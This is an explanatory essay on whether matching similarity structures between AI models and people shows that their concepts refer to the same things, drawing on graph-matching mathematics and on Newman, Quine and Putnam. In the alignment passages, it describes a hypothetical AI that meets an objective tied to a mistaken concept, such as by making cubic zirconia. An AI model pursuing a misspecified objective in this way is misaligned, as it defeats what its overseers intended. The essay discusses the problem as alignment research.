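# Does matching similarity structure show that an AI model and people refer to the same things?

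## Similarity, reference and why the difference matters

A similarity structure is the full pattern of how close each item in a set is to every other, as a person, a brain or a model represents them. Most people find a cat more like a dog than like a truck. Inside a language model, the numbers that stand for "cat" are likewise closer to the numbers for "dog" than to those for "truck". Researchers have compared such patterns over sets ranging from a couple of dozen items to nearly two thousand, and they often find a good match between AI models and people. Whether this match shows that the model has our concepts, in the sense that its concepts are about the same things in the world as ours, depends partly on mathematics, partly on the philosophy of language and partly on experiments.

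### From items to a similarity matrix

A neural network turns every input into numbers. Feed it a word or a picture, and each artificial neuron in a given layer takes on some level of activity. Those levels, written down in order, form a list called a vector. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe the usual result: words with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so "cat" lands near "kitten" and far from "truck". Real vectors have thousands of entries, but three entries are enough for an illustration:

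- cat = (1, 0, 0)
- dog = (0.90, 0.44, 0)
- truck = (0.10, 0.48, 0.87)

A common measure of distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. These three vectors all have length 1, apart from rounding, so the division changes nothing. Cat and dog have a cosine of 0.90 and a distance of 0.1. Cat and truck have a cosine of 0.10 and a distance of 0.9. Dog and truck have a cosine of 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.44 × 0.48, or about 0.30, and a distance of about 0.7.

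A similarity matrix is a table that gives the similarity or distance for every pair of items. Every item has distance zero from itself, and the distance from cat to dog is the same as from dog to cat, so *n* items yield *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate numbers. Three items yield 3 numbers, and 1,854 items yield about 1.7 million. MRC CBU's *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience*, a page from a Cambridge brain-research unit, describes how to build such a matrix from brain responses by recording the pattern that each picture evokes and taking 1 minus the correlation between two patterns as their distance.

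Psychologists can't read a vector directly from a person's mind, so they ask people for judgements. The direct way is to ask them to rate how similar the two items in each pair are. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) used judgements from 426 people with typical colour vision, who had rated pairs drawn from 93 colours on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The study averaged the ratings for each pair.

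People use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may be another person's 3. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, give this as the reason researchers turned to choices among three items. In the odd-one-out version, a participant sees three pictures and chooses the one least like the others, leaving the two most alike. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, used choices of this kind. Their 1,854 objects make more than a billion possible triples. According to *How the mind sees the world*, the team collected 1.46 million responses from about 5,000 people online, or 0.14% of the total. To cover the rest, they gave each object a list of numbers and adjusted the lists until they predicted the choices people had made. At this scale, the "human" matrix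 is therefore also the output of a fitted model. That is a reasonable way to get one, but it means that comparing it with an AI model's matrix compares two estimates.

People's similarity judgments also depend on how they interpret the question. In a task used by Linhardt and colleagues, people decided which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Given "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but "rat" was closer to "cat" in every model that had gone through only the basic stage of training.

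### Comparing two matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how alike two systems' structures are by correlating their similarity matrices for the same labelled items. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because no one knows which unit in a computer model corresponds to which recording channel in a brain. The same problem arises even between two copies of one network. Ramidi and Scharp point out that training the same algorithm twice on the same data leaves the vector for "cat" pointing in two different directions, because each run starts from random values. RSA can still compare the two systems because it uses the distances between items within each system rather than the raw numbers.

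Suppose that people's ratings and the toy model above give these distances:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 0.1 |
| cat–truck | 8 | 0.9 |
| dog–truck | 7 | 0.7 |

To compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, we subtract each column's average from its entries. The people's column becomes −4.33, 2.67, 1.67 and the model's becomes −0.47, 0.33, 0.13. We multiply across the rows and add the products, which gives 3.13. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares, which is 3.15, to get a correlation of about 0.99. Correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't matter that people's distances run up to 8 while the model's stay below 1. Many studies use Spearman's version, which compares only the rank order of the pairs. The match here is perfect on that measure.

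Three pairs prove nothing, and real studies add checks. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) split its human participants into two random groups and compared the groups with each other, because no model should be expected to agree with people better than people agree among themselves. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) shuffled the item labels 1,000 times to see what correlations arise by chance.

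The calculation above assumes that the model's "cat" corresponds to our "cat", because whoever drew up the table put the model's cat–dog distance in the same row as the human one. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, call this the "fixed mapping" assumption. If the model's "cat" really corresponded to our "dog" and its "dog" to our "cat", the model's column would read 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, and the correlation would still be 0.93. Swapping "cat" with "truck" instead drops it to −0.15. So in this example the distances are strong evidence against a mix-up of cats with trucks, but hardly any evidence against a mix-up of cats with dogs. Using more items does not necessarily solve the problem. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* cites a case where a correlation of 0.95 reflected agreement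 about broad categories only, with no match between individual items. The shuffling test does not solve it either, because it shows only that the experimenter's pairing beats random pairings, and a pairing with a few similar items swapped would usually beat them too.

Researchers have good reason to give a person's response and a model's response the same label when both were shown the same word or photograph. But that shared input is already some evidence about what the two responses concern. This evidence comes from the set-up of the experiment, so researchers should not attribute it to a high correlation.

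### What a concept is about

A concept here is whatever a person or a model uses to represent a kind of thing, an individual or a property. In experiments on AI models, a vector usually stands in for the concept. Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the thing or things in the world it is about. For example, the name "Venus" refers to a planet. The extension of a concept is the set of all things it applies to, including things nobody has encountered yet. The extension of "cat" includes all past, present and future cats.

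Agreement is harder to check for cases nobody has encountered yet. Ramidi and Scharp retell a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who made up the word "grue". In their version, a thing is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Two people, one with the concept green and the other with the concept grue, could sort all of those emeralds identically and still have concepts with different extensions.

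A word's extension can exclude something that looks almost identical to its members and include things that look very different from each other. Cubic zirconia, for example, is a manufactured crystal that, when well cut, looks so much like diamond that most customers cannot tell them apart. If those customers rated the similarity of photographs of gems and pebbles, they would rate the two stones as nearly identical, sapphires as less similar to them, and pebbles as less similar still. But only one of the two stones is a diamond, which matters to anyone paying for a ring. A rough, uncut diamond might be grouped with the pebbles in the same ratings, even though it is also a diamond.

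If the customers had also compared hardness, chemical composition and price, the imitation would have been further from the real diamond, which is a fair reason to want richer similarity data. But someone has to decide that composition counts for more than sparkle in settling what is a diamond, and a table of distances does not contain that decision. It also does not show how far a stone can be from a typical diamond before it stops being one.

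### Same structure, same reference, same work

A reported match between a model and people could mean any of three things: the two systems have the same structure, so that distances between concepts in one correspond to distances in the other; their concepts refer to the same things; or their concepts play the same role in what each system goes on to infer, say or choose. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) directly tests only whether the structure is the same.

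Even there the result holds only for the items tested. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple demonstration in which two numbers describe each object. One system compares objects by the straight-line distance between their positions, the other by the angle between their directions. Birds and bicycles formed clusters around the points (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart on both measures, and the two systems' matrices correlated strongly. Dogs and airplanes formed clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart in distance but lie in the same direction, and the correlation was low. The systems were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the choice of items.

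Similarity structure can also match when there is nothing to refer to. Ramidi and Scharp use the example of dragons, which don't exist. The word sits near the words for serpent and monster in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons sit near pictures of serpents and monsters. People can also refer to the same thing when their similarity structures differ. A gem expert and a child who has seen one engagement ring would rate the similarities among a tray of stones very differently, yet when the child asks whether the ring has a diamond in it, the expert's answer is about the same thing the child asked about.

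Linhardt and colleagues compared each model's internal distances with the majority human choice on 2,539 word triples, then put the same question to the model as a prompt and scored its written answers. In a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the distances agreed with the majority 80% of the time at the best layer, close to the 82% that individual people score. The written answers agreed only 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Few of the answers were invalid, so trouble with the format explains little of the gap. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 79% on both measures, so the gap is not a fixed limit of language models. Still, the small model's results show that a network can contain a human-like similarity structure that does not govern its answers.

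Not everyone accepts that structure and content are separate. Dujmović and colleagues contrast two views of content. The first is that content depends on how representations relate to things outside the system. The second, semantic holism, is that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all the other concepts in the same mind or language. For a holist, matching structure comes close to matching meaning, but meaning in this sense may not determine which things in the world a concept applies to.

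The distinction matters for AI safety because some proposals would tie an AI's objective to a concept the system has already learned. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes finding the AI's internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue, finding the general-purpose search process it uses to plan, and aiming that search at the concept. He restated the plan in *The Plan* (2025). It depends on the AI having a suitable concept, and a match in geometry looks like evidence that it does. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that signs of models converging on similar representations had raised hopes that advanced systems would be easier to align, but *An ontology of representations* disputes that inference. Tying an objective to things in the world that an AI can only infer is also hard for other reasons,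 which alignment researchers discuss as the pointers problem. In the jeweller's shop example, an AI whose objective was attached to a concept covering both zirconia and diamond could fully meet that objective by making zirconia, even if its RSA score on photographs of gems was close to 1.

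## Mathematical results: when two similarity structures can be matched in only one way

Without labels, a similarity matrix is just a table of numbers with its rows in an arbitrary order. Matching two such matrices means working out from the numbers alone which row of one corresponds to which row of the other. Mathematicians study this problem mostly under the name "graph matching", and they have worked out when the numbers determine the answer.

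### Four colours on a square

Suppose a person and a model both represent four colours as the corners of a square, in the order red, yellow, green, blue. Neighbouring colours are 1 apart and opposite colours are 1.41 apart. The tables of these distances for the person and the model are identical, except that the model's rows are not labelled with colour names. A matching pairs each of the person's colours with a different row of the model's table, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible matchings.

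A matching is distance-preserving if the distance between any two items equals the distance between their partners. Eight of the 24 matchings are distance-preserving. Red can go to any of the four corners. Green is 1.41 from red, so it must go to the opposite corner. Yellow can take either of the two remaining corners, and blue gets the last one, which makes 4 × 2 = 8. One of the eight is correct, and the other seven rotate or reflect the square, for instance by pairing every colour with the next one round.

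These wrong answers exist because the square has symmetries. A symmetry is a rearrangement of a structure's items that leaves every distance unchanged, and leaving every item in place counts as one. If two different matchings are perfect, meaning they preserve all distances, following one forward and the other back gives a symmetry of the first structure. So if a perfect match exists, there are exactly as many perfect matches as symmetries. The match is unique when the only symmetry is leaving every item in place. *Distributed Computation of Graph Matching in Multi-Agent Networks* (2020) states this rule for graphs.

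Real colours are not evenly spaced, and it takes little unevenness to remove the symmetries:

| Pair | Square | Red–yellow longer | Yellow–green also shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| red–yellow | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| yellow–green | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| green–blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue–red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red–green | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| yellow–blue | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Perfect matchings | 8 | 2 | 1 |

When the red–yellow distance is 1.2, the only wrong matching that still fits is the mirror image that swaps red with yellow and green with blue. That swap exchanges the yellow–green and blue–red distances, so it no longer fits if the two differ.

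But the yellow–green and blue–red distances, which rule out the mirror image, differ by only 0.1. Suppose measurement errors make the model's yellow–green distance 1.02 instead of 0.9 and its blue–red distance 0.93 instead of 1. The right matching now has squared errors of 0.0144 and 0.0049, or about 0.019 in total. The mirror image compares 0.9 with 0.93 and 1 with 1.02, for a total of 0.0013, so it fits better. In this example, the mirror image fits better whenever errors push the measured yellow–green distance above the measured blue–red one. If each measured distance has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, that happens about one time in four. With a standard deviation of 0.03, it happens about one time in a hundred. A structure with no exact symmetry can therefore still have near-symmetries, meaning swaps that change the distances by less than the measurement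 error.

### Searching for the best matching

Once the tables contain noise, no matching is perfect, and the task becomes finding the one with the smallest misfit. Write D[i,j] for the distance between items i and j in one system, D′ for the other system's table, and s(i) for the partner that a matching s gives to item i. The task is to choose the s that minimises

Σ over i, j of (D[i,j] − D′[s(i),s(j)])².

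Finding the best match between two similarity structures is a quadratic assignment problem. Kravtsova (2024), in *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance*, traces the name to economics, where Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann wanted to assign factories to sites so that plants that traded heavily with each other would be close together. The problem is difficult because no pairing can be evaluated on its own. Whether red fits row 3 depends on which rows yellow, green and blue are matched to.

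If we multiply out the square, the squared distances within each table add up to the same total for every s, so the best matching is the one that maximizes the sum of the products D[i,j] × D′[s(i),s(j)]. Relabelling also leaves each table's average and spread unchanged, so the best matching gives the highest Pearson correlation between the two tables. Representational similarity analysis, the ordinary method of comparison, computes the correlation for the experimenter's matching. Matching without labels involves checking whether any other matching would give a higher correlation.

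Checking every possible matching is feasible only for small sets. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible matchings, which a computer can check quickly. The 93 colours in the similarity study described earlier have about 10 to the power 144. The problem is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried to match image categories to their descriptions using distances alone. A leading commercial optimiser returned no answer within an hour and a half for more than 40 categories. Their own solver could prove its answers optimal for up to about 40 categories, but not for 100.

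### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

For larger sets researchers often use Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which replaces the all-or-nothing matching with a soft one. It works as follows:

1. Give every item the same weight, 1/n for n items. Replace the matching with a table Γ in which Γ[i,k] is the amount of item i's weight that goes to item k of the other system. Each row and each column must add up to 1/n. An ordinary matching has a single non-zero entry in each row, but a soft one may send half of red to one item and half to another.
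2. Score the table by adding up (D[i,j] − D′[k,l])² × Γ[i,k] × Γ[j,l] over all i, j, k and l. Every mismatch between two distances counts in proportion to how far the table pairs i with k and j with l.
3. Start from some Γ, often a random one. Treat it as fixed for the moment, and work out how badly item i's distances would fit if i went to k, for every i and k. That gives each assignment a price.
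4. Find the cheapest table for those prices. This is an ordinary optimal transport problem, which computers solve well. Most programs also add an entropy term that favours spread-out tables, because they can then find the answer quickly by rescaling rows and columns in turn.
5. Put the new table in place of the old one, recompute the prices, and repeat until the score stops falling. Then pair each item with whichever partner received most of its weight.

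*Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* (Houry, Feydy and Vialard, 2026) shows that, even with soft matching, the lowest possible score without the entropy term is zero exactly when a distance-preserving mapping exists.

The procedure can stop at a wrong matching because it only takes steps that lower the score. For the four colours, using the distances in the last column of the table above with no noise and giving each item a weight of 1 for simplicity, the right matching scores 0 and the mirror image scores 0.04. A table that mixes the two matchings equally scores about 5.7, because it treats red as partly in yellow's place and so partly at a distance from itself. Any small step away from the mirror image raises the score, so a search that arrives there stops at a local optimum, which is better than everything nearby but not the best overall. Kravtsova proved that the problem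 is non-convex for every pair of finite structures, so the standard methods can't guarantee finding the lowest score.

Houry and colleagues studied these false solutions by matching a human figure with raised arms to a running one. They used distances along the skin and started the search from 500 random points. The runs ended in 25 different local optima. One was the correct alignment, which had the best score and was reached from more starting points than any other. The others swapped body parts, mainly left and right. On a problem with ten image categories, Schnaus and colleagues found that a standard soft-assignment solver never reached the best solution and got 33.5% of the pairs right on average, while exact solvers got all of them right. So when a Gromov-Wasserstein search fails to match two systems, the structures may differ, or the search may have stopped at a false solution.

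The usual remedy is to run the search many times. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* ran 500 searches per comparison, varying the starting table and the amount of smoothing, and chose the result with the lowest score without using the labels. *Semidefinite Relaxations of the Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) offers a slower method that in some cases comes with a proof that its answer is the best possible. A researcher can also supply a few known pairs, as Houry and colleagues did in another test with the top of the head and the tips of the arms and legs. This steers the search towards the intended solution, but those pairs are labels, so the distances alone no longer account for the result.

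The problem also has convex versions, which have no false optima where a search could get stuck. But when symmetry allows several perfect matchings, a convex method also accepts every mixture of them as a solution, according to *Exact Recovery with Symmetries for the Doubly-Stochastic Relaxation* (2017). For the plain square, one such mixture assigns a quarter of each colour to each corner, so it doesn't show which colour belongs to which corner. *On spectral properties for graph matching and graph isomorphism problems* (2014) reports that when noise leaves two graphs similar but not identical, the true matching is almost never the solution of the common convex version, but almost always the solution of a non-convex one.

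### Why more items usually help

Two concepts have only one distance between them, and swapping the concepts doesn't change it. As a set grows, each concept has a longer list of distances to the others, and two concepts are less likely to have the same list. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, call this list the concept's signature. They took one set of concept vectors learned from text and another learned from labelled images, generated thousands of matchings scrambled to different degrees, and checked whether the two sets of distances agreed better when more pairs were correct. The rank correlation was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, but it rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

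The amount of information in the distances explains the trend. Wu, Xu and Yu (2021), in *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching*, study an idealised case in which each distance in one table has correlation ρ with its counterpart in the other, and the pairs are independent. Identifying one matching of n items takes about n log n units of information. Each pair supplies about ρ²/2 units when ρ is small, and there are about n²/2 pairs, for a total of about n²ρ²/4. Setting the two amounts equal gives ρ² = 4 log n / n. Wu and colleagues proved that this is a sharp threshold for large n. The best-fitting matching is almost certainly correct for every item when ρ² is above the threshold, while no method can match even a small fixed fraction of the items correctly when ρ² is below it.

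The formula is exact only in the limit, but it gives an idea of the scale:

| Items | Pairs | Yes-or-no answers needed to single out one matching | Answers needed per pair | Threshold for ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 93 | 4,278 | 479 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 1,854 | 1,717,731 | about 17,500 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Real similarities narrow down the possible matchings less than this because they are not independent. If orange is close to red and red is close to crimson, then orange can't be far from crimson, so the third distance adds less information than the first two. In the colour study, two tables correlated at 0.71 but still yielded almost no correct matches.

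### When more items do not help

In *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) replace independent distances with points scattered in a space of d dimensions, where the second system's points are noisy copies of the first's. When d is small compared with log n, a perfect match requires the noise, relative to the spread of the points, to be well below n^(−2/d). A match in which the share of errors approaches zero as n grows requires it to be well below n^(−1/d). These limits shrink as n grows because neighbouring points are closer together, so less noise is enough to swap them. In three dimensions, going from 10 items to 1,000 lowers the limit for a perfect match from about 0.2 to 0.01. Wang and colleagues also show that seeing the points' coordinates as well as their distances would not relax these limits.

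*Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a researcher can recover the whole matching between two high-dimensional systems by knowing only whether each pair of items is near or far. This holds for any fixed positive correlation between the two systems' points, provided that there are enough items and that the number of dimensions exceeds a certain power of log n, where n is the number of items. The paper's algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it has to try every possible partner for several items, and the number of such items rises as the correlation falls. The paper roughly estimates that a correlation of 0.5 between the near-or-far tables would require at least 17 of them. The running time would then grow roughly as n to the power 19, which for 93 items is about 10 to the power 37 steps. Two structures can therefore have a unique matching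 even when nobody has a practical way to compute it.

The favourable case is one in which the tested items differ in many independent ways. Colours differ in only about three, so they don't qualify, even though a language model's vectors have thousands of entries.

It also matters which items are added. Adding white to the plain square, at a distance of 1 from all four colours, leaves all eight symmetries in place, because white doesn't help distinguish one colour from another. Adding orange instead, at 0.5 from red, 0.7 from yellow, 1.2 from green and 1.1 from blue, leaves only the right matching. Similarly, a hundred extra photographs of pebbles will not separate diamond from cubic zirconia if each pebble looks as different from one stone as from the other. A set with 50 such pairs of near-duplicates has 2 to the power 50, or about a million billion, matchings that fit almost equally well.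 They all match each pair to the right pair, but all but one of them swap the two items in at least one pair.

Roads and Love measured how little such errors lower the correlation between the tables. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered it by 0.16% on average. Swapping concepts from different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument, lowered it by 1.31%. They also found incorrect matchings that scored higher than the correct one, especially in small sets. A search can therefore pair the groups correctly but mix up the items inside them. *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience* lists this outcome as a group-to-group correspondence, alongside one-to-one and shifted correspondences.

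### Concepts that only one system has

So far both systems have had the same set of concepts. If the model has a fifth colour that the person lacks, the standard method can't leave it out, because it must match all the weight on both sides. Each of the person's four colours has a weight of 0.25, but each of the model's five can take only 0.20. Each of the person's colours must therefore send at least 0.05 to a second partner, even if the four shared colours otherwise match perfectly. CAJAL's *Tutorial 5*, part of the guide to a program for comparing the shapes of brain cells, describes the same problem with two neurons that are identical except for one extra branch. It solves this with an "unbalanced" version of the method, which can leave some weight unmatched in exchange for a penalty. The user has to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too low, the method drops concepts that do have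 partners, and if it is too high, the method forces partners on concepts that have none.

Gaps of this kind are likely between systems that learn from different sources. Schnaus and colleagues give the example of "freedom of speech", which occurs in text but has no obvious counterpart in pictures. Goldwasser, Kalai and Gruber (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, analyse translation between two languages without translated examples, when the speakers may not talk about the same subjects. In their two simplified models of language, the error rate falls as the languages become more complex and as the common ground between them grows. Their theory concerns texts rather than tables of distances, but success depends on rich structure and overlap, as it does in the matching results.

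### What a unique match connects

A unique match between a person and a model pairs each of the model's concepts with one of the person's. The person's concept of red is about red things, but the calculation doesn't use that fact. If the walking distances between four villages, in kilometres, were the six numbers in the last column of the colour table, the same proof would show that the villages match the four colours perfectly and in only one way. Any reason for saying that an item in the model stands for a colour rather than a village therefore has to come from outside the two tables.

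## Logical arguments that structure leaves reference open

The four villages matched the four colours because the six walking distances between them happened to have the right values. Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, pointed out that a match doesn't require this coincidence. If we may choose which relation among the villages counts as closeness, any four villages will match the colours, and so will any four pebbles. Later philosophers used a similar freedom to argue for the indeterminacy of reference, the thesis that several incompatible assignments of referents fit all the relevant facts equally well. Most of their arguments concern whole languages, but they also apply to similarity judgements, because those are only a small part of what people say.

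### Any collection can have any structure

Newman was replying to Bertrand Russell, who held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. When we hear notes of different pitch, for example, we can infer that their causes differ in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but not what that respect is like in itself. Newman compared such knowledge to what someone could tell a blind man about a picture.

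By his definition, two collections have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that a relation R holds between members of one collection exactly when a relation S holds between their partners in the other. R and S can be different relations. For example, if each of four people is acquainted with exactly two of the others, the group has the same structure as four dots joined by lines in a ring.

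The argument against Russell then runs as follows:

1. If we know only the structure of the unperceived world, all we can say is that there is some relation among its parts that has a certain structure W.
2. In Russell's own logic, a relation is just the set of pairs (or larger groups) of things that it holds between.
3. From any collection with the right number of members, we can choose a set of pairs that has structure W.
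4. So Russell's claim is true of every collection of the right size, and it tells us only how many things there are.

The same reasoning works for distances. We can pair a penny, the Moon, Mount Everest and a sneeze with red, yellow, green and blue respectively, and define a quantity called "remove" between them. The remove between the penny and the Moon is 1.2, between the Moon and Everest 0.9, between Everest and the sneeze 1, and between the sneeze and the penny 1. The two remaining pairs get 1.41. Measured by remove, these four things have exactly the similarity structure of the four uneven colours, but we learn nothing about them from the match because we chose the values to produce it.

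Newman considered the reply that "remove" isn't a real relation. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, which is true of "remove". He then showed that excluding fictitious relations achieves little. Suppose there are four events, labelled a, α, β and γ, and we want a structure in which a is linked to each of the others and there are no other links. A relation defined only by listing those three pairs would be fictitious. But the relation "has a label from a different alphabet" links the same pairs, and it is more than a list. Russell can't object to the labels, because anyone who knows the structure of the events has a map of them and can name each event after its point on the map. A similar method works for any number of events and any structure.

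To exclude relations like this one, we would have to call them trivial and others important. Newman saw no basis for doing so. If we know only which things two relations hold between, we can't compare their importance, and he thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality of the world. He added that even a good list of important relations would not be enough without evidence that some structures are missing from it.

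His own remedy was to accept that we know at least one relation among unperceived events directly. He suggested "causal proximity", which holds between events that are near each other in space and time. A claim about which events stand in this relation can be false, so it is informative. But the remedy gives up Russell's position, since we would then know something about the world besides its structure.

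Philosophers still dispute how much Newman's objection rules out. Much of the debate is about Ramsey sentences, which restate a theory by replacing each term for something unobservable with "there is some relation such that". *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) argues that such a sentence implies whatever the theory implies about our observations, but beyond that implies only how many things there are. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two ways to read Russell. He may have meant that some relation or other has the structure, in which case his claim is only about how many things there are. Or he may have meant that we know one particular structure of relations, which is far from trivial but still doesn't identify the objects. On either reading, a similarity matrix isn't enough to show reference.

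### Rabbits, stages and parts

The philosopher W. V. Quine started from behaviour instead of structure. In his best-known example, from 1960, a linguist visits a community whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word out in many situations, finds that people agree to it only when a rabbit is in view, and translates it as "rabbit".

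But other translations fit the same observations. "Gavagai" might apply to brief stages in rabbits' lives or to attached rabbit parts. It might also name the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or the abstract property of being a rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a rabbit stage and a rabbit part. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part.

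Questions about sameness don't settle what "gavagai" means either. Suppose the linguist points at a rabbit, points at it again a minute later, and asks whether this is the same gavagai. The answer is yes. Since the linguist pointed at one rabbit but two rabbit stages, "gavagai" seems to mean "rabbit". This follows only if the linguist has correctly translated the words for "the same". If those words mean "belongs to the same animal as", the answer would also be yes if "gavagai" meant "rabbit stage", because both stages belong to one animal. Counting has the same problem, because the words for "two gavagai" could mean that the stages in view belong to two animals. Whatever the linguist asks, a change in the translation of words like "same" and "two" can compensate for a change in the translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that facts about which sentences people accept, and when, do not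 settle what their terms apply to. This is his thesis of the inscrutability of reference.

Similarity ratings don't settle what a concept refers to either. Every photograph of a rabbit also shows a rabbit stage and several rabbit parts, so a person with the concept of a rabbit and a model with the concept of a rabbit stage could produce identical similarity matrices for a thousand animal photographs. The difference could matter when an AI is given an objective. If it has to maximise the number of rabbits that ever live, eight rabbits that live for a year each are better than one that lives for eight years, but the two outcomes are equally good if it has to maximise the number of rabbit stages.

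Quine accepted that a working linguist would choose "rabbit". The linguist assumes that the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and no short word for their stages. This is a sensible assumption about people, who have bodies and needs like ours. But with an AI model, part of what we are trying to find out is whether it is like us in such respects.

### Changing every referent at once

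Rabbits and rabbit stages are in the same place, but Quine showed with proxy functions that reinterpretations don't need to meet that restriction. A proxy function assigns a proxy to each object, and no two objects have the same proxy. We then reinterpret every name so that it refers to the proxy of its old referent, and every predicate so that it applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to. For a physical object, one possible proxy is the rest of the universe. "Flopsy is a rabbit" then means that the universe minus Flopsy is one of the things that consist of the universe minus a rabbit. The sentence is true in the same circumstances as before. Quine concluded that it makes sense to ask what a word refers to only relative to another language whose words we take at face value.

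*Is Structure Not Enough?* (2022) uses this idea to defend Russell. It denies that Newman showed structural claims to be uninformative and suggests that such claims may be the most we can hope for. But if people's own words have referents only relative to a translation, a match in structure can't show that an AI model's concepts have the same referents in any stronger sense.

Hilary Putnam (1980) made the argument more general in *Models and Reality*. He asked what could single out the intended interpretation of a language, meaning the assignment of referents that its speakers have in mind. He argued that theoretical constraints (all the sentences the speakers accept) and operational constraints (which come from measurement and observation) are not enough, even together. His simplest argument for this uses a permutation, which reassigns the things in a collection among themselves. Iseda (1997),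 in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, uses three words and five objects to illustrate a version from Putnam's 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*.

An example with three stones is enough to show how it works. A jeweller has a diamond, a cubic zirconia and a glass bead, and has named them Ada, Bo and Cy. The language has two predicates, "is a diamond" and "is harder than". The permutation sends the diamond to the zirconia, the zirconia to the bead and the bead to the diamond:

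| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada" | diamond | zirconia |
| "Bo" | zirconia | bead |
| "Cy" | bead | diamond |
| "is a diamond" | applies to the diamond | applies to the zirconia |
| "is harder than" | diamond over zirconia, diamond over bead, zirconia over bead | zirconia over bead, zirconia over diamond, bead over diamond |

"Ada is a diamond" is true on both the usual interpretation and the permuted one, where "Ada" refers to the zirconia and "is a diamond" applies to it. "Cy is harder than Bo" is false on the usual interpretation because the bead is softer than the zirconia. It is also false on the permuted interpretation, where "Cy" refers to the diamond and "Bo" to the bead, because the pair (diamond, bead) is not on the new list.

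The same holds for every sentence in the language. The permutation applies to both names and predicates, so a simple sentence keeps its truth value. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on whether its parts are true. A sentence about every stone or some stone still covers the same three stones. So every sentence keeps its truth value, even though all three names and both predicates now refer to different things. The argument works for any number of things, and with *n* things there are *n*! interpretations of this kind, counting the usual one.

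By the earlier result about unique matches, only one matching preserves the hardness order of the three stones, because a strict order has no symmetry. But that result does not rule out the permutation, because it assumes that "is harder than" stands for hardness on both sides, and the permutation changes what it stands for. If something ties "is harder than" to hardness, the truth values leave only one possible referent for each name. Tying only "Ada" to the diamond is not enough, because we can still exchange the referents of "Bo" and "Cy" and adjust the predicates.

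One might expect the two interpretations to come apart if circumstances were different. Putnam closed that gap in the 1981 book by letting the referents vary with the circumstances. He replaced cats with "cats\*" and mats with "mats\*":

| Circumstances | Cats\* are | Mats\* are | Is a cat on a mat? | Is a cat\* on a mat\*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | yes | yes |
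| A cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | yes | yes |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | no | no |

"A cat is on a mat" therefore has the same truth value in every possible situation, whether its words refer to cats and mats or to cats\* and mats\*. Asking a speaker or a model about imaginary cases would not reveal which of these the words refer to.

*Models and Reality* relies on a different piece of logic, the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. It applies to theories in first-order logic, the standard formal language for words such as "all", "some" and "not". If any interpretation makes such a theory true, then so does one that uses no more objects than there are whole numbers. This holds even for set theory, which proves that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Putnam showed that unintended interpretations would remain even if we also fixed the value of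 every measurable quantity at every point with rational coordinates. Under Newman's objection, we can still learn from structure how many things there are, but by this argument we can't learn even that for infinite collections.

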